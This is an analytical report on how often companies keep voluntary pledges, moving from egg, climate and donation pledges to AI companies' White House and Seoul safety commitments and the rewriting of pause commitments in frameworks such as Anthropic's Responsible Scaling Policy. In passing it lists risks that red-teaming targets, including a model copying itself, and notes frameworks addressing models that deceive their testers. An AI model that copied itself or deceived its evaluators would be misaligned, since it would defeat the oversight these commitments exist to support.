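The kind of promise matters a lot, even within one industry. A related pledge, the Better Chicken Commitment, requires companies to meet all of a set of welfare standards for chickens raised for meat. Polanco's analysis put fulfillment at 6%. Many European companies have until 2026, but a 2025 report by Compassion in World Farming found that very few of the 93 most influential ones would meet the deadline, according to Ingredients Network's *Animal welfare standards remain a worry as chicken commitments wane* (2025).

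### Political donations after January 2021

On January 6, 2021, supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol, and 147 Republican members of Congress voted against accepting some of the presidential election results. Many large companies then said they would suspend political donations, but their terms differed. Citigroup paused all donations from its political action committee (a fund that collects money from employees and gives it to candidates) for three months, and JPMorgan Chase did so for at least six. Microsoft suspended donations through the 2022 election to the members who had voted against accepting the results.

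Outsiders can check these promises without relying on the company, because political action committees must report their donations to the Federal Election Commission. Deciding what counts as a broken promise is harder. A company that "suspended" donations without saying for how long could resume them at any time without contradicting itself. It could also keep its promise as worded while giving to a trade association that supported the same politicians. Any success rate for these pledges would depend heavily on how one counts such cases.

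The success rate for these pledges also changes differently over time than the rate for the egg pledges. When companies promise to do something, the rate tends to rise the longer researchers wait, because those that miss the deadline can still follow through later. When companies promise to refrain from something, the rate can only fall, because every promise starts out kept. A high rate a few months after the announcement is therefore weak evidence that companies will keep refraining for years.

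### Climate targets that fell due in 2020

The best evidence on what happens when many pledges fall due together comes from companies' targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies with targets for 2020, using data from CDP, an organization that runs a yearly environmental survey of companies. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it buys.

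| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported meeting the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Reported on the target to the end and missed it | 88 | 8.5% |
| Stopped reporting on the target before its outcome was known | 320 | 30.7% |

More than three times as many companies dropped their targets from their reports as admitted missing them. The airline Finnair, for example, had a target for 2020, but its financial statements no longer mentioned it when that year arrived. It had set new targets for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

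Only 15% of the companies that dropped their targets did so in 2020, so the pandemic doesn't explain most of these cases. Companies that dropped their targets were more likely than companies that met theirs to have been behind schedule in earlier years, which suggests that some expected to fail. Others seem to have replaced their targets with more ambitious ones. In the energy industry, about 39% of companies dropped their targets and only two reported missing one.

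Companies that received more press coverage about emissions were more likely to meet their targets and less likely to drop them. But in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, only about 57% of companies met their targets, compared with 71% elsewhere, mainly because more of them dropped their targets. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target quietly than to miss it. Another possibility is that companies elsewhere exaggerate their success because nobody checks. US companies completed more of their announced buybacks after a rule required them to report those specific purchases, but a general duty to disclose environmental information may not stop a company from dropping a particular target.

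### How the press and investors reacted

The press reported the failures of only three of the 88 companies that missed their targets: FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan. All three had acknowledged the failure in their sustainability reports. The researchers found such reports for 78 of the 88 companies, and only 26 acknowledged missing the target. All twelve companies that issued press releases about the outcome had met their targets. The press did not cover the targets that disappeared.

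Share prices did not react significantly when it became public whether companies had met their targets. Companies that missed them also saw no significant worsening in press sentiment or environmental ratings, and no significant change in shareholder proposals. Press sentiment and environmental ratings had improved when companies first announced the targets.

The study covered only 88 failures, so it could have missed a small penalty. The result also doesn't show that investors are indifferent, because hardly any could have known about the failures. After news articles about the failures at Kraft Heinz and FedEx, the companies' shares fell by about 6% and 4% relative to what the researchers expected, and both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases can't establish much, since share prices move for many reasons. But if publicity causes the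 penalty, companies that report a failure will suffer more than those that hide it.

### Counting only the companies that report

Someone who looked only at companies that reported a final outcome would find that 633 of 721, or 88%, had met their climate targets. This is an example of reporting bias, where the available results differ systematically from the missing ones. If r is the share of companies that report, s their success rate and u the success rate of the others, the true rate is

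r × s + (1 − r) × u

The value of u is usually unknown. The true rate would be 61% if every company that dropped its target had missed it, and 92% if they had all met their targets.

Jiang and colleagues could narrow this range because many companies that stopped reporting on their targets continued to report their emissions. Among those with targets for total emissions, 63% would have missed. If the same was true of all 320 companies, u is 37% and the true rate is

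0.69 × 0.88 + 0.31 × 0.37 = 0.72

The success rate would be 16 percentage points too high if we counted only the companies that report, and 11 points too low if we counted every dropped target as a failure. A forecast of how often companies will meet their targets and disclose it should still use 61%, because outsiders could not confirm the other successes.

Even 61% may be somewhat too high. The companies reported their own progress, and the sample left out any that had stopped answering the CDP survey. A company that met one target and dropped another also counted as a success.

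The egg figures also leave out companies that did not report, so the averages are probably too high. In 2021, 71% of the companies in EggTrack reported any progress on their pledges, according to FMCG Magazine's *The demise of the cage is inevitable*, and only 55% of those with global pledges reported on them. Compassion in World Farming dealt with this in the 2024 edition of EggTrack by classing companies that had a pledge but did not report as "Laggards", along with those that had gone backward.

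The groups that track egg pledges also campaign for them, so they have reasons both to show that campaigns work and to criticize companies that fall behind. Their figures may be accurate, but a forecaster should check what each one counts before using it.

### Keeping a promise that changes nothing

A company can also keep a promise by doing what it would have done anyway. Suppose that 80% of the companies that promise to install a filter comply, but 75% of all those that promised would have installed one anyway. The promise then changed the behavior of only 5% of these companies. Researchers can't observe what a company would have done without its promise, so they compare companies that made a promise with similar ones that didn't.

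The chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the period that King and Lenox studied. If they had followed only members of Responsible Care, without comparing them with nonmembers, the program could easily have looked like a success. Lenox later told the *Duke Chronicle* that the improvement came mainly from public pressure and more efficient production.

Laws make it hard to tell how much the egg pledges have influenced companies. The European Union has banned the smallest cages since 2012, and ten US states have banned them or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens, as Faunalytics notes. A supermarket that goes cage-free in one of those states may be keeping its pledge, obeying the law, or both.

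The climate study did not compare companies that had targets with companies that had none, so it can't show whether the targets reduced emissions. Companies that dropped their targets cut emissions by about as much as those that met theirs, which gives some reason to doubt that meeting a target reflects unusual effort. It is even harder to judge whether distant targets change what companies do. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) note that companies may adopt long-term net-zero targets to satisfy outsiders because such targets are hard to verify in the near term.

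Someone who only wants to predict whether a company will keep a pledge doesn't need to know whether the pledge influenced the company. Evidence that the company already planned to act is a good reason to raise the forecast. But a government deciding whether to accept pledges in place of a law needs to know how much they change what companies do, and a high compliance rate doesn't measure that.

### Base rates from these pledges

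Responsible Care does not belong in a table of success rates because its code set no pollution target for members. For the other pledges, the 48% and 61% figures come closest to measuring disclosed compliance by the original deadline.

| Pledge | Share kept | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Cage-free eggs, due by 2024 | 92% | Pledges fulfilled by mid-2025, including late ones |
| Cage-free eggs, due before 2026 | 64% | Pledges that companies said they had fulfilled by February 2, 2026, including late ones |
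| Cage-free eggs, due in 2025 | 48% | Fulfilled pledges among the 415 in EggTrack with that deadline |
| Better Chicken Commitment | 6% | Pledges fulfilled by February 2, 2026 |
| Climate targets for 2020, all companies | 61% | Companies that reported meeting a target and did not report missing another |
| Climate targets for 2020, companies that reported an outcome | 88% | The same successes, leaving out companies that dropped their targets |
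| Climate targets for 2020, estimated true rate | 72% | The same successes plus an estimated 37% of the companies that dropped their targets |

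## The first AI safety commitments and how they were scored, 2023 to early 2025

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House about AI safety. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI made almost the same promises that September, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies said they would start immediately, but the text set no deadlines, and only one of the eight promises required them to publish anything. Nobody was responsible for monitoring them. These promises were therefore much harder to check than a pledge with a clear target and a deadline, such as buying only cage-free eggs by 2025.

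### What the companies promised

- Red-teaming: have people inside and outside the company try to make a model cause harm, including through weapons, cyberattacks, bias or the model copying itself.
- Information sharing: tell other companies and governments about dangers and about attempts to get around safeguards.
- Model-weight security: protect unreleased weights from theft, including by the company's own staff.
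- Outside reporting: reward outsiders who find flaws, for example through a "bug bounty" program.
- Watermarking: make it possible to tell whether a company's AI created a sound recording or an image.
- Public reporting: publish what each new model can and cannot do, and the results of safety tests.
- Research on risks to society, including risks to privacy and children.
- Help with major problems such as cancer and climate change, and education about AI.

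Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the companies did not explain how red-teaming results would affect whether they released a model. A company could therefore find a serious danger, release the model anyway and still keep its promise.

The July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available. In September, the White House changed it to cover models more powerful than the company's own best model. Otherwise, a company well behind the leaders, such as Salesforce, could have signed without ever building a model that the commitments covered. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues took effect.

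### The first year

In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and all except Inflection replied. Heikkilä found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, outside reporting and public reporting.

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published around the same time, quotes Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed the companies' safety work. He thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. For example, the bug bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, but the commitment was so vague that these programs arguably still complied.

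Testing had the same problem. The article cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A rushed test could still meet a commitment to test. Even when companies said their red-teaming was comprehensive, outsiders often did not know what the companies had tested or found.

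### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

Wang and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to measure compliance. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting the original text, and scored all 16 companies on each indicator. They accepted only evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024, such as technical reports and policies, and ignored leaks and press reports. When an indicator applied to a particular model, they judged the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3.

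Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. The whole team discussed the rest until they agreed. Two scorers who each awarded points at random in about half the cases would agree about 50% of the time, so the actual agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague promises and to differences in how much detail companies published.

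Some of the final scores are also debatable. Google and Amazon did not get the point for red-teaming all the required risks, because they had not shown that they tested how their models use tools. Anthropic got that point, although the reason given does not mention tool use. OpenAI got a point for including its AI systems in its bug bounty, but Transformer reported in 2024 that the program excluded problems with the company's models. The program may have changed between that report and the scoring, but the evidence cited for the point is OpenAI's original announcement from 2023.

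### The scores

In the study by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The average was 53.3%, based on individual scores that add up to 256 out of 480 points, though the journal's summary gives 52% and the published abstract gives 54%.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
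| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74.4% |
| Other companies | 10 | 40.7% |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded five days after the White House announcement. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six companies had the six highest scores.

The average scores for the eight promises vary just as widely. The last column of the next table shows how many companies received every available point for each promise.

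| Promise | Indicators | Average score | Companies with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | 4 | 92% | 14 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 1 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | 1 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 2 |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 2 |
| Major problems and education | 3 | 35% | 0 |
| Outside reporting | 2 | 34% | 3 |
| Model-weight security | 3 | 23% | 1 |

Very few companies could show that they had fully kept a promise other than the one on watermarking. As with share buybacks, an average score of 53% therefore does not mean that companies kept about half of their promises.

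### Points for promises that did not apply

The watermarking score is high partly because half of the companies did not need to do anything to earn full points. Wang and colleagues automatically gave all four points to the eight companies, including Anthropic and IBM, whose flagship models did not produce sound or images. Amazon's model produced images but no sound, so it got one automatic point. Automatic points made up 33 of the 59 points awarded for watermarking.

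Excluding those 33 cases, companies earned 26 of the 31 remaining points, or 84%, which is still the highest score for any of the promises. But that score is based on only eight companies, one of which, Apple, scored zero.

Automatic points also explain why the final version of the study by Wang and colleagues still gives two averages for model-weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. Palantir automatically received all three points because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. The companies earned 11 out of 48 points (22.9%) if those three are included and 8 out of 48 (16.7%) if they are not. The paper's statement that 11 companies scored zero is also correct only if Palantir is counted as one of them.

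One average counts Palantir as fully compliant and the other as completely noncompliant, so neither is ideal. Leaving Palantir out gives 8 out of 45, or 18%.

Removing the 36 automatic points from the study lowers the overall average from 53.3% to 49.5%. It also widens the gap between Forum members and other companies from 34 percentage points to 40, because most of these points went to companies outside the Forum. Without these points, companies earned full marks for only 15 of the 119 promises that applied to them, or 13%.

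A forecaster should use about 50% as the chance that a company will publish evidence of a particular step, and 13% as the chance that it will publish evidence of everything it promised under one heading.

### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers did not find enough published evidence. The reasons they recorded describe very different situations.

| Company and indicator | Why it scored zero |
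|---|---|
| Adobe, security of model weights | The researchers found nothing relevant |
| IBM, security of model weights | It sold security services to clients but did not clearly say that it used them for its own models |
| Cohere, limits on access to weights | It limited access to its cloud systems but did not mention weights |
| Meta, detecting insider threats | It said that it intended to do this but gave no evidence that it had |
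| Microsoft, reporting safety evaluations | It published evaluations, but none on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |

Meta stated an intention, but there is no evidence that it followed through. This is the kind of case a forecaster would like to count. Adobe may have had excellent security and never described it. Microsoft published something, but not enough to satisfy the researchers.

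Non-disclosure could explain most of the low score for model-weight security. If companies publish evidence of half the measures they take, then evidence for 18% of the measures implies that they took 36%. If they publish evidence of only a fifth, they took almost 90%. The study's data are consistent with either possibility.

Wang and colleagues note that at least one company had published evidence for each of the three measures, so the others could probably have disclosed more without harming their security.

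A score of zero is easier to interpret for public reporting, because the companies had promised to publish. The researchers could still have missed a document, since companies often remove pages or bury them deep in their websites.

Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model without first checking whether the promises covered it, so some zeros may also be for models that the promises never covered. Microsoft's flagship in the study, for example, was Phi-4, a small model that may not have been more powerful than the models available in July 2023, such as GPT-4.

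### Wording, commercial interest or type of company?

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be more precise. Precise wording would make compliance easier to judge, but their scores do not show that companies are more likely to keep precise promises. One sentence of the White House text commits companies "generally" to five things, and the researchers scored companies on four of them. The wording is equally vague for all four, yet 12 of the 16 companies got a point for advancing safety research, 11 for protecting children and 10 for advancing privacy, while only two got one for empowering their trust and safety teams.

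Much of that difference may come from the criteria the researchers had to invent. A company could earn the first point by publishing research or releasing a tool, but the last required evidence that it had given its safety team adequate resources or authority. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organizations, even though Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

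Specific promises had mixed results too. All 16 companies met the promise to join a forum on safety standards, because they had all joined a consortium run by a US government agency. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for red-teaming that covered every risk on the White House list, which is much harder than joining a consortium.

Commercial interest fits the data better. The seven parts of the public reporting promise can be compared fairly because they all concern publication and apply to the same companies.

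| What companies promised to report | Companies that did, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | 16 |
| Inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Limitations | 12 |
| Appropriate uses | 12 |
| Risks to society | 7 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 |

Companies advertise their models by describing what the models can do, and a list of prohibited uses may protect a company if a customer misuses its model. Safety tests are expensive, and their results can be embarrassing.

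However, strict criteria explain some of this pattern. Apple, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia also published safety evaluations but got no point, in most cases because the tests did not cover the most severe risks. If all five had received one, 10 companies would have earned the point for safety evaluations. Bug bounties also fit the commercial explanation poorly. Companies have good reason to publicize rewards that they want people to claim, but the average score for outside reporting was only 34%.

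The overall scores differ mostly by type of company. Membership in the Frontier Model Forum alone accounts for about 75% of the variation between companies. Joining the Forum itself earned members two points for information sharing, but with those two indicators excluded, members still averaged 73% and other companies 42%.

It is much less clear what about these companies made the difference. The Forum's members build some of the most advanced models, so the promises fit their business better than that of a company like Adobe. They are also large or well funded, attract a lot of attention and have staff who write the kind of document the researchers were looking for. All six were also among the first seven signatories. The seventh, Inflection, was not a member and scored 36.7%, below the average for companies that signed in September. This is weak evidence that signing early did not matter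 much by itself, since it is only one company.

The study also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did, because it did not compare signatories with companies that never signed, or measure what each company was doing before it signed. Some of the evidence is older than the promises, so some companies could keep parts of their promises without doing anything new. Meta got two points for university partnerships it had announced in 2022, and Salesforce got one for joining a child-safety task force announced in 2019.

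A forecaster judging a new promise of this kind would do best to start with the type of company, then lower the estimated chance that it keeps the promise if the promise is expensive to keep or the results could embarrass the company. Careful wording makes it easier to tell afterward whether the forecast was right.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

A promise can be hard to judge even when it includes a number. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to study how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

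The promise was much more specific than one to "advance AI safety research", and it involved computing power, which was scarce and which the company's other teams also wanted. But it covered only a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the amount would not grow as the company acquired more. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the team would get 20, or an average of 5 a year over four years. If the company's total later grew to 400 units, those 20 would be only 5% of it. OpenAI also did not say how it would spread the amount over the four years, so it could give the team very little at first without clearly breaking the promise.

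The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work into its other research.

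A forecaster in May 2024 would have had good reason to expect OpenAI not to keep the promise, although it was not due until July 2027 and OpenAI could in theory have given the same amount of computing power to other alignment researchers. The team was gone, and outsiders did not know how much computing power OpenAI had secured or how much of it went to alignment. This is only one case, and the evidence comes mainly from former staff and anonymous sources, who had information that a study limited to company publications would have missed.

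### The Seoul commitments

Companies also began making commitments to governments at international summits. At the first summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a *Politico* report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

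At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the summit in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai.

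Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, explain how they chose them and describe how they would keep risks below them. The thresholds were supposed to be defined so that someone could assess whether a model had crossed them. The companies also had to explain what role, if any, governments and other outsiders would play in checking their work. The full text is available in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

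Unlike the White House commitments, these promises linked test results to a decision. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. A company could comply with the rest by publishing a good document, but it could show that it would keep this pause commitment only if it built a model that was too dangerous.

### Who met the Paris deadline?

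The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, graded all 16 signatories just after the deadline. Ten, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. The ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, breaks these results down further in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

| Result after the February 2025 deadline | Companies | Share |
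|---|---|---|
| Fully met the commitment | 6 | 38% |
| Partly met it | 4 | 25% |
| Fell short | 6 | 38% |

Whether partial cases count as successes depends on what is being forecast. Meta published its first framework a week before the deadline, and xAI published only a draft. Both count if the forecast is that a company will publish some kind of framework, but neither counts if it is that a company will do everything it promised by the deadline.

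The 38% success rate is below the 48% for cage-free egg pledges due in 2025 and the 61% for climate targets. But with only 16 companies, chance could easily explain the difference from the egg pledges. If we treat the companies as a random sample, the 95% interval for the underlying rate is about 18% to 61%.

The rate also depends on which signatories count. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) listed additional organizations by February 7, 2025, three days before the Paris summit. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute put the total at 20. With that total, the rate would range from 30% if none of the four newcomers had fully complied to 50% if all of them had. A company may sign just before a deadline because its framework is ready, so including late signatories could make the promise look more effective than it was.

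Some of the original signatories needed to do little or nothing new to comply. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the Seoul summit, said that companies would publish frameworks "unless they have already done so". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published theirs. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), a progress report released before the Paris summit, cited the framework the company had published in December 2023, five months before Seoul. If these three companies were among the six that fully complied, only three of the other 13 fully complied after making the promise.

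### How good were the frameworks?

The Midas Project also graded the companies' policies. Anthropic's B- was the highest grade, and six companies got an F. The reviewers credited Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others with addressing serious risks, such as models that deceive the people testing them and the use of AI to make biological weapons. But they found every company's thresholds vague and incomplete.

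This makes the figure of six fully compliant companies look generous. The commitment requires that it be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, which seems hard if the threshold is vague. Perhaps none of the companies fully complied on a strict reading, while about ten did on the loosest, which requires only some attempt at a framework. The graders were also advocates who wanted stronger policies, and assigning letter grades involves more judgment than checking whether a document exists.

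Some companies attached conditions to their frameworks. Meta wrote that it would apply certain security measures only as far as was "commercially practicable". Google wrote that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Neither condition appears in the Seoul commitments. Each condition allowed the company to do less than its framework described without contradicting the framework.

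The Seoul text allowed companies to change their approach if they publicly explained why. A company could therefore publish a strong framework in time for Paris, weaken it a year later and argue that it had kept its word. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that, by July 2026, reviewers had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their earlier pause commitments. A count taken in February 2025 could measure whether companies had published frameworks but not whether they would stick to them.

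## AI commitments rewritten, kept and written into law, 2025 and 2026

Once companies had published safety frameworks, outsiders could check whether they followed them. A promise in a framework can end in four ways:

- Kept: the company complies with the original promise.
- Broken: the date passes or the stated danger appears, and the company does not do what it said.
- Revised before it bound: the company changes the text before it has to act on it.
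- Left to lapse: the company neither acts nor changes the text, and stops mentioning the promise.

Revision is a particular problem for safety frameworks because their most important promises are conditional. A company that promises to pause if a model becomes too dangerous may not have to act for years, and until then it can rewrite the promise without having broken it.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

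Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly" required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version that took effect in May 2025, described the pause in more detail. It set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon. A model that crossed this threshold needed stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic wrote that if a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security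 Standard". If it could not adequately reduce the risk from an existing model, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights.

A footnote already contained an exception. If a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own requirements, since its model would add little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

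Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced these rules on February 24, 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Situation | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards are not ready | Pause training of equally or more capable models | No general promise to pause |
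| A competitor goes ahead without such safeguards | Anthropic may lower its requirements | No promise to pause |
| Anthropic has a clear lead | No special rule | Delay until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All relevant competitors have strong safeguards | No special rule | Delay until Anthropic at least matches them |

Anthropic's old policy required it to have the safeguards unless a competitor behaved badly. It now has to delay only if it is far ahead or if every relevant competitor behaves well. The second condition is hard to meet. If four competitors are about to build highly capable models, and each independently has a 70% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all four do is only 24% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

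### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic's announcement (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company alone might be unable to put some of the safeguards for more advanced models in place. RAND, a research organization, had judged the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic also told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition".

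Anthropic says it recognized in 2023 that it probably could not meet some of the later requirements alone, but hoped governments would be helping by the time it reached those requirements. Its promise therefore depended partly on a forecast about governments that turned out to be wrong. The financial officers' investment plans similarly depended on inaccurate profit forecasts, and in both cases the stated intentions could have been sincere.

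Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted this result in July 2024, writing that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns. Gallagher quotes their prediction in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, along with an account by Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy. Karnofsky said that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities, but he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

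### Was the commitment broken?

Anthropic says it revised the policy before reaching the levels that would have caused the most trouble, but at least one threshold was getting close. On February 10, 2026, it reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult (Anthropic, 2026, log of policy changes). Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy two weeks later. Crossing that threshold would not by itself have required a pause, since Anthropic already had the required security. Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had reduced the risk from models with harmful goals to an acceptable level.

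The old policy also allowed Anthropic to change it, with the board's approval and after consulting an outside trust. Even so, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. Outsiders had good reason to take the original promise seriously. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, describes it as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

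"Revised before it bound" seems the fairer description, because there is no clear evidence that Anthropic ever carried on when the old text required a pause. But if Anthropic later trains a model that would have required a pause under the 2025 text, and doesn't pause, it will have failed to comply with its original commitment, unless the footnote about competitors applied.

Anthropic has continued to revise its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, issuing four versions in the 20 months to May 2025 and five more between February and July 2026. Some changes strengthened it, such as giving the outside trust the power to request external reviews. In version 3.1, from April 2026, the company added that it might pause even in situations its promises do not cover. The wording in version 3.4, from July, is that it "would strongly consider pausing". A company can hardly break a promise to consider something,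 so this is evidence of Anthropic's attitude more than a new commitment.

Frequent revision lowers the probability that any conditional promise leads to action. If a model does become too dangerous, the company pauses because of its promise only if the promise is still in force, the company recognizes that the condition has been met, and it then follows through. With invented probabilities of 60%, 70% and 80%, the result is

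0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.34

A forecaster who considered only the last step would estimate 80%. The pressure Karnofsky described affects the middle step, which outsiders can rarely observe.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which now sets two danger levels, High and Critical. The 2023 version also had Low and Medium, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI also stopped requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation.

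The framework still contains a pause commitment. When a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI has to "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this allows OpenAI to resume once it has written the standard down, but another, stricter passage requires that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk during development. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch judged the new text clearer than the old one but in substance "not much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not state how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

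OpenAI also added a clause about competitors. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states that if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI presented the clause as a response to changes among leading developers and attached four conditions: it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. The clause is similar to Anthropic's old footnote. The duty to announce the adjustment matters most to a forecaster, because otherwise OpenAI could lower its requirements without outsiders knowing.

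The evidence on Google DeepMind and Meta is thinner. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies, reports one reviewer's view that Google DeepMind had "effectively" voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta had retreated from its own. It also notes that some companies cited what competitors might do. Google's framework already included a condition about competitors' actions by the Paris deadline in February 2025.

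By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the idea of slowing or pausing AI development under some conditions. But every proposal depended on several companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms they could verify, and no company offered to go first. No company can bring about these conditions alone, so the statements are nearly useless for predicting what any one of them will do now.

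### What the 2026 index measured

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas covering 37 indicators. Each expert could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area and then averaged the areas, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0.

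| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

One sentence in the report gives OpenAI a C+, but the table gives it a C. The C is probably right, because OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 points that a C+ is worth.

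The reviewers graded how good each company's policy was, not whether the company complied with it. Anthropic got the highest grade for its safety framework even though the reviewers criticized it for dropping its pause commitment. A detailed policy can get a better grade than a vague one that the company has never weakened, so a company's grade is weak evidence of whether it will keep a particular promise.

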